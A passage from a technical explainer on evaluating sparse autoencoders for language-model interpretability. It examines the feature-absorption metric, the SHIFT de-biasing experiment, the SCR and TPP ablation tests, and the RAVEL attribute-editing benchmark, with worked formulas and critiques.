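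Multiplying by the activation matters because an absorbing latent may align only weakly with the probe. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the letter direction.

### Giving up the ablation

The original metric had much stricter criteria for counting a token as absorbed. All the main latents had to be inactive. Chanin and colleagues then gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of the word in question, and estimated how much zeroing each latent would change the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for it) minus the mean logit of the other letters. The largest effect had to exceed the next largest by at least 1.0, and the latent responsible had to have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with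 the probe. The absorption rate was the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

For the word "short", ablating the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. The effect disappeared when the ablation was repeated with the letter direction removed from that latent. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed component to spell the word.

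The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so zeroing latents at the word changes almost nothing. Ablation is also slow, and it needs a model that can do the spelling task on request. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggested using projections instead, and SAEBench adopted the idea. (David Chanin was also one of the two people who implemented SAEBench's version.)

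Projection also captures partial absorption. In an experiment on artificial data where the general feature varied in strength, its latent's activation often dropped from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific feature was present. The original metric doesn't count such cases, or those where several latents share the absorbed direction. Karvonen and colleagues inspected SAEs by hand and found that in some of them most of the absorption took one or both of these forms. Chanin and colleagues had expected their rate to underestimate absorption. They still thought that for anyone who wants to use a latent as a classifier, it was better to count only cases where the latent doesn't fire at all, since a weak activation is still an activation.

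SAEBench gave up the causal evidence that ablation provides. A large projection shows that a latent writes the letter direction into the reconstruction, but later layers may not use it. Most of SAEBench's results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where ablation would still have worked, so the benchmark dropped it there for speed and a uniform rule.

Jakub Dvořák, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, compared the projection and ablation approaches on a different property, whether a token is capitalised. His projection rule, which was stricter than SAEBench's because it required one latent to dominate, found absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, against 3% when a random direction replaced the real one. The ablation metric found none in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B and none in 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B. The larger model answered the capitalisation question with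 91% accuracy, and the ablation metric did detect first-letter absorption at the same layer, so the zero isn't explained by the model being unable to do the task or by the metric being unable to detect absorption at that layer. This is a blog post about one property in one model family, and 12% is not far above 3%. Still, one would expect this disagreement if some latents overlap with a concept's direction without the model relying on them.

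### What the default thresholds let in

SAEBench became more permissive between its beta and its paper. The project page by Karvonen and colleagues still has the earlier rules.

| | Original metric | SAEBench beta, December 2024 | SAEBench paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main latents | All silent | Fail to classify the token | Contribute less than the full projection |
| Latents that can absorb | One | One | Any number |
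| Minimum cosine with the probe | 0.025 | 0.025 | −1 |
| Minimum contribution | Ablation effect 1.0 above the next | 40% of the projection | 0 |

The minimum cosine is −1, the minimum share is 0, and the cap on the number of absorbing latents equals the SAE's width, so none of these settings excludes any latents. The only remaining filter is that a latent's projection must be positive. Almost any latent that points even slightly towards the letter direction can therefore count as absorbing.

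Many latents will point slightly toward the probe direction by chance. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. For example, a token might have 60 active latents unrelated to spelling, each with an activation of 5, half with a cosine of 0.02 and half with −0.02. Their contributions of +3 and −3 cancel in the reconstruction, but the formula counts only the +3. If the main latents also contribute 3 and fall even slightly short of the full projection, the token's absorption is 0.5, although no latent has absorbed the letter. The old cosine threshold of 0.025 would have removed these latents, though about one random direction in nine would still pass it. Chanin and colleagues had meant it only as a quick filter before the ablation.

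It is hard to tell how much of this background is in the published scores. A higher L0 means more active latents and so more chance overlap. Yet Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, which suggests that background does not dominate on Gemma-2-2B. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the reverse on GPT-2, where the mean absorption of their BatchTopK SAEs rose from 9.1% at an L0 of 60 to 32.4% at 240. Background could explain part of this rise, since chance overlaps are larger in GPT-2's shorter activation vector. It can't explain all of it, because their count of full absorption, where the main latents are inactive, also rose.

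Without a minimum share, a token can also score as complete absorption when the SAE has lost most of the letter direction. Suppose the full projection is 10, the main latents are inactive and the other latents together contribute 0.1. The formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0) = 1, even though the SAE has lost 99% of the letter direction. The beta would not have counted this token. Under the paper's defaults, nearly every token that the main latents miss scores 1 whatever the cause, and Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tend to have letter latents that miss many tokens. Splitting can also count as absorption, because a latent that covers a real subset of a letter's tokens but adds only 0.02 to F1 is not a main latent.

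It therefore seems safest to read the reported score as a measure of how concentrated the SAE's positive signal for a letter is in the few latents a person would pick out. A score of 0.75 does not mean that absorption affects a quarter of the tokens. Comparisons between SAEs with the same L0 on the same model are more reliable, since chance overlap should affect them about equally.

It is also necessary to check which absorption number a published figure uses. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes the software as reporting one score for tokens where the main latents fail and a separate "absorption fraction" that includes partial absorption. The formula above gives the fraction.

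### Letters as a stand-in for other concepts

Spelling is a convenient test case because a program can label every token in the vocabulary without error, and "short" starts with S in every context. Few other hierarchies are so strict or so easy to label. Karvonen and colleagues also expect absorption in cases like "pig implies mammal" and "India implies Asia", but testing these would require a list of animals or countries and a model that represents the general category whenever the specific one appears. Small models probably represent even spelling weakly, which is one reason Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on Gemma-2-2B. The average also gives a rare word fragment the same weight as a common word, so it does not measure how often a latent would fail on ordinary text.

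Dalili and Mahdavi applied the first-letter thresholds to ten families of related concepts in GPT-2. At an L0 of 120, a TopK SAE had a mean absorption of 21.7% on letters and 52.7% on the families. At an L0 of 60, the Matryoshka SAE had the most absorption of three standard designs on letters (17.9%, against 11.6% for TopK and 9.1% for BatchTopK) but the least on families (32.0%, against 49.2% and 48.8%). The family scores are noisy, with a standard deviation of up to 18 points over three seeds, and Dalili and Mahdavi propose a rival design that does best on them. Under their own theory, the high scores could also have another explanation. If a family such as the months occupies several dimensions, an SAE has to spread it over many latents, and a single probe direction will make this look like absorption. Even with these caveats, a ranking on letters is weak evidence for a ranking on other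 concepts.

Some work measures absorption without a probe. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, define absorption as a general concept's latent failing to fire on part of a more specific concept. Checking this requires only labels and activations, but it does not establish that another latent has taken over. They found that on Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160 or more, the general latent fires along with the specific one in most cases. A forum post, *looking for feature absorption automatically*, describes an attempt to remove the need for labels as well by searching for latents that have similar effects on the model but never fire on the same token. The method did not work in practice, so a researcher still has to choose the hierarchy in advance.

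### A diagnosis of one fault

Chanin left absorption out of the 2026 audit because the test is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not to measure overall quality. Karvonen and colleagues also call it diagnostic. An SAE can have little absorption because it failed to learn the latents that would absorb the letter. For example, it can't absorb the "s" in "short" into a latent for that word if it never learned one. In the beta, ReLU SAEs appeared to have low absorption, but they had the most of any design after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the earlier result was probably due to many dead latents, which never fire.

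Under the audit's criteria, a quality metric should improve as an SAE trains and rise with the SAE's true quality. The absorption score could fail both criteria and still detect absorption correctly, because an SAE has to learn specific latents before they can absorb anything. Excluding the score is therefore reasonable, but it means the audit doesn't estimate how much the score varies between runs of the test. That variation matters for a diagnostic test too, especially when people use it to rank architectures.

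## Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

SAEBench dropped ablation from its absorption test but uses it in two others, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Both set a few latents to zero and measure how a probe's accuracy changes. They grew out of an experiment in which a person used SAEs to repair a biased classifier, so they are closer than sparse probing to how a researcher might want to use latents. Unlike sparse probing, they also use the decoder.

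### SHIFT, the experiment behind both tests

If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier can tell the two professions apart perfectly by detecting gender. Most remedies need some labelled examples that break the pattern, such as male nurses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) for cases without such examples. A person examines the latents that influence the classifier and removes those irrelevant to the task.

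The trial used Bias in Bios, the set of short biographies that sparse probing also draws on, which has labels for both profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, while the test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, averaged over the tokens of each biography. SHIFT had four steps:

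1. Estimate how much zeroing each latent would affect the classifier, using SAEs at 16 places in the model. This gave 67 influential latents.
2. Inspect each latent by hand, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most without it. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many latents in the set simply detected gendered pronouns or names.
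3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
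| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column compares the classifier's answers with the person's gender, so 50% means the answers no longer reveal it. The last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender. Removing latents that a person chose by hand, without seeing gender labels, worked as well on average as removing latents chosen with those labels. Marks and colleagues abandoned this manual approach for neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

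The task was easier than it looks, however. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that zeroing ten latents at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token, raises profession accuracy to 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts and training a probe on layer 1 gives 93.7% without any SAE. The post attributes the problem to the dataset, not the method. It still matters for SCR because half of its tasks use these biographies, and an SAE may need little more than good latents for "she" and "he" to remove gender from them.

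### Automating the person's part

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned SHIFT into a score for SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (November 2024), which NeurIPS lists as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks*. They reasoned that an SAE with separate latents for gender and profession should allow a cleaner repair than one that mixes them. To score many SAEs, they had to replace the person who read the latents, and they tried two ways to do this.

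The first method closely follows SHIFT. It ranks latents by their influence on the biased probe, uses a language model judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to identify those related to profession, and zeroes the rest. For each latent, the judge received the five texts that most activated it and the five tokens it most promoted, then rated its relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The judge often gave related latents a 0, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as a relation.

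They also labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the judge disagreed with them. The final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of latents and would agree on 64% by chance, kappa is 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. Karvonen and colleagues had set 0.4 as the level for reasonable agreement, so gender only just passed. If they computed kappa on the same 60 examples that guided the revisions, even these figures are probably somewhat high.

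The second way needs no judge. It trains another probe to detect gender and zeroes the latents that contribute most to that probe, much as Marks and colleagues did when they used gender labels to choose 55 latents. SAEBench uses this version. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the selected latents turned out to be interpretable and to match the intended concepts, so a judge would add cost and possible bias for little benefit. But the change alters what the test measures. SHIFT was meant for situations without gender labels and worked because a person could understand the latents, whereas SCR needs the labels and doesn't check whether a person can understand the latents. It measures only how well the SAE separates two concepts the experimenter already knows about.

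### SCR step by step

For professors and nurses, the test runs as follows:

1. Make a biased set of male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear probe for profession on the biased set. It will pick up some mixture of profession and gender.
3. Train a separate probe for gender, score every latent by its contribution to that probe, and select the N latents with the largest scores in absolute value.
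4. Set those N latents to zero and measure the biased probe's accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced set.
5. Express the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement.

The score in step 3 is called an attribution score. For latent $i$ and a probe with weight vector $P$, it is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot P)\,(\bar a_i^{\,+} - \bar a_i^{\,-}),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\bar a_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,-}$ are its mean activations on texts with and without the concept. The dot product gives the effect of one unit of the latent's activation on the probe's output. The difference in means removes latents that are active all the time. Suppose a latent for "she" has a dot product of 0.5 with the gender probe, and mean activations of 3.0 on women's biographies and 0.2 on men's. Its score is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. A latent for commas might have a dot product of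 0.8, but if its mean activation is 4.0 on both, its score is zero.

In step 4, SAEBench computes what the SAE failed to reconstruct, zeroes the chosen latents, and adds the missing part back. The probe therefore reads

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} a_i d_i ,$$

which is the original activation minus the contributions of the selected set $L$. This means that SCR does not punish an SAE for poor reconstruction as such. It does punish an SAE that never learned about gender, because the gender information is then in the reconstruction error and reaches the probe untouched.

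The final score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} .$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the biased probe's accuracy before and after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired concept. Suppose the biased probe has an accuracy of 0.60 on the balanced set, ablation raises this to 0.74, and the oracle reaches 0.95. The score is then (0.74 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.14/0.35 = 0.40, so ablation has closed 40% of the gap to the oracle. An SAE scores 0 if ablating its latents has no effect on accuracy, and can score below 0 if ablation removes information about profession along with gender.

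On the same scale, the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues removed by hand would score 0.86, and the 55 neurons would score 0.44. SAEBench scores are usually lower, partly because the test uses a single SAE and fewer latents. With N = 20, Chanin measured an average of 0.26 for the Gemma Scope SAE used in the sparse-probing runs.

### Which signal the biased probe learns

SCR works only if the biased probe has learned much of both the gender and profession signals. On the balanced set, the same answer is correct for both labels when the example is a male professor or a female nurse. For female professors and male nurses, any answer is right about one label and wrong about the other, so higher accuracy on one label means lower accuracy on the other. The probe's accuracies on the two labels can therefore average at most 75%.

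If the probe relies almost entirely on profession, removing gender can hardly improve it. The normalisation also becomes unstable because the gap to the oracle is small. With a base accuracy of 0.92 and an oracle at 0.95, a change of one percentage point would move the score by 0.33. Karvonen and colleagues therefore picked pairs of classes for which the biased probe was at least 60% accurate on both labels. They also had to adjust the probe's training settings, which affect the score.

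Their results show that the balance between the two signals depends on the language model. The accuracies after ablation are the best any of their SAEs achieved.

| Model | Classes | Gender, before | Profession, before | Gender, after | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor / nurse | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect / journalist | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
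| Gemma-2-2B | Professor / nurse | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect / journalist | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

On Pythia-70M, the probe relied more on gender, and removing gender latents helped it to recognise professions, as in the original setup. On Gemma-2-2B, it relied more on profession. To get a change large enough to tell SAEs apart, Karvonen and colleagues had to remove profession latents instead, so that the probe became better at recognising gender. The score is calculated the same way, but a high score then does not measure the removal of an unwanted bias. The reversal also slightly weakens the objection about pronouns, since no equally short list of words would remove a profession from a biography. The forum post's criticism that the dataset is too simple probably still applies, because words such as "nursing" and "university" reveal a lot about the profession.

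SAEBench runs SCR on eight pairs. Four are pairs of professions: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. The other four come from Amazon reviews, with product category in place of profession and the reviewer's sentiment in place of gender. For example, one probe is trained on data in which all book reviews have one sentiment and all CD reviews have the opposite. The training and test sets are the same size as in sparse probing.

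### TPP and its grid of probes

SCR needs texts with two labels that an experimenter can force to coincide, and few datasets have them. TPP works with any texts sorted into several classes. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon categories (toys and games, mobile phones, industrial supplies, musical instruments and electronics).

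The test trains one probe per class to separate that class from a random mix of the others. For each class, it selects the N latents with the highest attribution scores for that class's probe. The scores here are signed because only latents that contribute to the class are of interest. The test then zeroes the selected latents and measures the accuracy of every class's probe. Repeating this for all five classes gives a grid of 25 accuracies.

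Here is a smaller grid with three classes and invented numbers:

| Latents set to zero | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Accountant's | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Architect's | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Attorney's | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Zeroing the accountant latents lowers the accuracy of the accountant probe by 0.25, the architect probe by 0.02 and the attorney probe by 0.06. The architect and attorney drops average 0.04, so the score for accountants is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 for architects and 0.29 − 0.03 = 0.26 for attorneys. The TPP score is the average of the three scores, 0.22.

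In general, let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after zeroing the latents for class $i$. With $m$ classes,

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl[(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(A_j - A_{i,j})\Bigr] .$$

This is the target class's drop in accuracy minus the average drop of the others. The formula in the SAEBench paper calculates each difference as accuracy after ablation minus accuracy before, which would give −0.22 for the grid above and make the best SAEs' scores the most negative. The 2024 paper has the same reversal and also takes maxima where SAEBench takes averages. The signs in the printed formulas appear to be a mistake, because published TPP scores are positive and Chanin describes the metric as a difference between drops.

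SCR and TPP scores are on different scales. TPP scores are not normalised, and a probe that has lost all its information should still be right about half the time if half its test texts belong to the class. A probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can then lose about 0.45, so the best possible TPP score is far below 1. Actual scores are much lower when N is small. Chanin measured TPP scores of 0.045 with 20 latents and 0.345 with 500 for the same Gemma Scope SAE that scored 0.26 on SCR with 20.

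### Why zeroing is a stricter test than steering

Other tests in SAEBench change latents more freely. The unlearning test, for example, steers the model by setting them to large negative values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that steering can succeed even when an SAE has spread a concept over many latents, because a large enough change to a few of them can alter the model's behavior. Setting a latent to zero, by contrast, only removes that latent's contribution.

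Suppose five latents each add 2 to a probe's output for "attorney", for a total of 10, and the probe predicts "attorney" whenever the total is positive. Setting one latent to minus five times its usual value changes its contribution from 2 to −10, which brings the total to −2 and flips the prediction. Zeroing the same latent leaves a total of 8, so the prediction doesn't change. To remove the evidence completely, the experimenter has to find and zero all five. Karvonen and colleagues say a small set of latents should contain the whole concept, a property they call completeness.

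The other property they want is isolation, which means that different concepts should have different latents. Zeroing also makes isolation harder to achieve. Someone who is steering can pick the one latent of the five that responds only to attorneys and leave alone another that also responds to accountants. But removing everything about attorneys requires zeroing both, which lowers the accountant probe's accuracy.

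The TPP grid shows removal and isolation separately. Incomplete removal leaves the target probe accurate, and poor isolation lowers the accuracy of the other probes. SCR combines the two in one number. An SAE could score 0.40 by removing part of the gender signal and leaving the profession signal intact, or by removing all of the gender signal but also damaging the profession signal. The difference might well matter to someone choosing between SAEs.

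Accuracy is also a coarse measure of completeness. In the example, removing up to four of the five latents leaves the answer unchanged, so an SAE gets no credit on that text until it has removed nearly everything. Texts differ in how strong their evidence is, which smooths out this threshold over a test set. Still, the effect may explain much of why TPP scores are so close to zero at small N.

### How the 2024 study checked the scores

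No one knows the correct SCR or TPP score for an SAE, so Karvonen and colleagues checked whether scores met their expectations of rising as an SAE trained and having a single peak as L0 changed. They trained standard ReLU and TopK SAEs on 200 million tokens for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and added JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. The main results are for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 latents ablated after filtering by the language-model judge.

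TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outscored standard ones on both tests. Their SCR scores peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100. The best L0 for TPP was quite different, a difference that Karvonen and colleagues left for further study. On average, SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score in the first 10% of training, or 20 million tokens. On TPP, TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final score by the same point, while standard SAEs took until 31% of training to do so.

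They also repeated the original experiment on Pythia-70M. Ablating latents in a single TopK SAE raised the biased probe's accuracy from 59% to 90%, slightly better than the 88% they obtained with 16 standard SAEs spread across the model. This is good evidence that a better SAE can make the repair easier. But a standard SAE at the embedding layer alone raised accuracy to 86%, in line with the forum post, which left little room for a better SAE to improve the result.

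The tests separated the SAE designs as hoped, but this is fairly weak evidence that the tests measure disentanglement. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs were already known to reconstruct activations better than standard SAEs at the same L0, so a test that only measured reconstruction quality would also have separated them from standard SAEs. Another group trained the JumpReLU SAEs, so their design was not the only difference.

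The training curves show that the score responds at least partly to learning. However, it is already 85% complete after a tenth of training, which leaves little room to reflect what the SAE learns afterwards. In the 2026 audit, Chanin advises against using either metric because both can decline as an SAE trains and neither reliably tracks the true features in synthetic data.

Across SAEs, scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. Karvonen and colleagues took this as support for the version without a judge, which takes seconds to compute once the activations are stored. But these correlations only compare two versions of the same score, so they don't show whether either version agrees with a person's opinion of an SAE. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variation in one score unexplained by the other, which is enough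 to change the order of SAEs with similar scores.

The filter clearly mattered in one case. Without it, a standard SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP for Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's L0 of about 9,000, almost four times the length of the activation vector. The scores with and without the filter began to agree once training had made the SAE sparser. Most SAEs that people compare are far sparser, but SAEBench runs TPP without the filter, so a high score from a very dense SAE deserves some suspicion.

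### The number of latents and the choice of concepts

There is no principled value for N. A good SAE might represent gender with one latent or with thirty, and nobody knows which number is right. In the 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues raised N until the SAEs' scores differed by a statistically significant amount, and found that larger models needed a larger N. The clear separation between designs is less impressive because they chose N partly to produce it. SAEBench instead runs both tests at several values from 5 to 500 and concentrates on 20, because a person could still inspect 20 latents by hand. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns ease of inspection rather than how the model stores the concept. The choice of N also affects which SAEs score best, at least at the extremes.

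Both tests also use a narrow range of data, drawn from the same two datasets of biographies and product reviews. The 2024 study could not use the reviews with Pythia-70M because probes on that model were poor at recognising product categories. Averaging over several pairs of classes reduces the influence of any one pair, but all the pairs within a dataset share the same writing style and shortcuts.

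Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests depend on people's assumptions about which concepts an SAE should separate, and that the model may organise concepts differently. TPP, for instance, assumes that accountants and attorneys should have separate latents, but a language model might well use one feature for office work for both. An SAE that captured this feature would have a latent that contributes to both probes, and zeroing it for one profession would lower the accuracy of the other profession's probe. The SAE would lose points for describing the model correctly. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the two scores only as additional evidence within a broader set of tests.

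## RAVEL and the editing of single facts

RAVEL measures how an edit changes the language model's output, whereas SCR and TPP measure its effect on a probe. Suppose a model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". RAVEL tests whether changing some of the SAE's latents at the word "Paris" can make the model answer "Japan" to the first prompt while it still answers "French" to the second. This should be possible if the SAE has separate latents for country and language.

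RAVEL stands for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the dataset to compare many kinds of interpretability methods, including SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues added the test to SAEBench in March 2025, after the beta, because it measures effects on the model's own output.

### Copying Tokyo into Paris

The new values come from a second entity, so the edit uses activations that the model really produces. With Paris as the entity to edit and Tokyo as the source, SAEBench's version works like this:

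1. Run the model on the dataset's prompts and keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates that it answers most accurately.
2. Encode the activation at the last token of each entity's name, where a model that reads from left to right has probably gathered what it knows about the entity.
3. For the attribute being edited, learn a mask that marks each latent as one to copy or one to keep.
4. Overwrite Paris's values with Tokyo's for the latents marked "copy".
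5. Decode the result, put it into the residual stream in place of Paris's activation, and read the model's completion.

A small invented example shows an edit to the country:

| Latent (invented) | On "Paris" | On "Tokyo" | Mask | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 0 | Copy | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 5 | Copy | 5 |
| French language | 3 | 0 | Keep | 3 |
| Capital city | 2 | 2 | Keep | 2 |

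Nobody chooses the mask by hand. Each latent has a trainable number $m_i$, and during training the edited value is a blend of the two originals,

$$h_i = \bigl(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\bigr)\, h_i^{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, h_i^{\text{Tokyo}},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the temperature $T$ from 1 to 0.0001, which pushes almost every blend towards all Paris or all Tokyo. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask for two passes over 7,000 examples. In half of them the model should give the source's answer, and in the other half it should keep its original one. A separate set of 3,000 examples supplies the score.

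SAEBench uses two of the five kinds of entity in the original dataset, cities and Nobel laureates. The attributes for cities are country, continent and language, and those for Nobel laureates are country of birth, field and gender.

### Cause, Isolation and their average

For an attribute $A$, write $A_E$ for its correct value for the edited entity and $A_{E'}$ for its value for the source. Cause is the share of prompts about $A$ for which the edited model gives the source's value:

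$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\bigl[\text{answer about } A = A_{E'}\bigr].$$

Isolation uses the same edit but prompts about the other attributes, whose answers should stay as they were:

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\bigl[\text{answer about } B = B_E\bigr],$$

with $n$ the number of attributes. The disentanglement score is the plain average of Cause and Isolation. If editing the country works on 70% of country prompts, and leaves 85% of language answers and 65% of continent answers intact, then Cause is 0.70, Isolation is 0.75 and the score is 0.725.

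The useful part of this scale starts at about 0.5. An edit that changes nothing has a Cause near 0 and an Isolation near 1, and an edit that replaces Paris with Tokyo entirely should have roughly the reverse. Either way the average is about 0.5. Scores well below that usually mean that the edit has damaged the model's answers, which can happen when an SAE reconstructs badly. (SAEBench leaves the reconstruction error out of the edited activation here, although it puts it back in SCR and TPP.)

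An appendix to Chanin's audit describes the sub-scores differently. There, the test ablates latents instead of copying values, "disentangle" measures whether the other attribute stays fixed, and "isolation" combines the two. The audit's numbers fit the definition above. For the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, Cause is 0.676 and Isolation is 0.736, and their average is 0.706, exactly the reported disentanglement score. For the 16,000-latent SAE, 0.655 and 0.736 average to 0.6955, and the audit reports 0.696. In both cases Isolation is higher than the other two scores, so it cannot be their average. The mistake seems to be confined to the description, but it affects how to interpret the audit's noise figures, because disentanglement, the steadiest sub-score, is the average of the other two.

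### How the skyline of 0.87 is built

Even a perfect SAE might not score 1, because the model may not represent two attributes separately. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained a supervised method on the same task and used its score, 0.87, as a skyline, or high mark, to compare SAEs against.

The method builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions for the task, whereas a mask over an SAE can only choose among the SAE's fixed directions. DAS rotates the activation vector into new coordinates, copies some of those coordinates from the source, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the model gives the source's answer. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version, MDAS, also trains on prompts whose answers should not change. For the skyline, Karvonen and colleagues trained such a rotation and a mask over the rotated coordinates together.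 They used ten passes over the data instead of two because there was more to learn, and judged by inspection when training had converged. A full rotation of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions has about 2.65 million free parameters, compared with 65,000 for a mask over the widest SAEs.

So the attributes are close to separable at that layer, and the model doesn't account for most of the shortfall of an SAE that scores 0.7. Measured from 0.5, the SAE that scores 0.706 gets a little over halfway to the skyline. But 0.87 isn't a hard ceiling, since a more flexible supervised method might beat it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components improved substantially in a contest on a related benchmark that also scores edits of this type.

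### The original study on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared eight methods for finding what to copy in the residual stream of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They used two test sets, one with entities not seen in training and one with unseen prompt templates. The scores are percentages averaged over all five kinds of entity.

| What the edit copies | How the method finds it | New entities | New prompts |
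|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | No selection | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Classifier weights | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | Classifier weights | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace | Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons | Mask trained on edits | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons | The same, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| A subspace | DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace | MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

"Neurons" here are the vector's own coordinates. For the SAE, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to predict the attribute from the latents, then copied the latents whose weights exceeded a threshold.

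The SAE's Cause and Isolation scores differ widely, though their averages look respectable beside the other rows. On unseen cities, the latents chosen for language changed the language in only 5.0% of cases (Cause) and left the other attributes alone in 91.8% (Isolation). The average is 48.4, about the same as for making no change at all. The country latents changed the country in 70.0% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 40.4%. On the same attribute, MDAS scored 65.6% for Cause and 82.7% for Isolation.

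This is weak evidence against today's SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained a basic ReLU SAE on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity, far less than the 500 million tokens used in SAEBench. The classifier may also have picked the wrong latents, since a latent can predict the language even if the model doesn't use it to produce that language. And because the neurons were chosen with a mask trained on edits and the SAE latents with a classifier, the differences in the table could come from the quality of the units, the quality of the search, or both.

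Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues examined, as were latitude and longitude. Changing one tended to change the other, even when training penalised this. Language and continent were easier to separate. The Paris example, which requires changing the country but keeping the language, is therefore one of the harder cases. Some of the difficulty may arise because the model sensibly infers one attribute from another. If it infers the continent from the country, it should place a Paris in Japan in Asia, but the test counts "Asia" as a failure of isolation. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible and regard inseparable attributes as a finding about how the model organises knowledge.

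Scores from different layers also aren't directly comparable. The Isolation score for MDAS's country edits, for example, rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

### The same mask for neurons and latents

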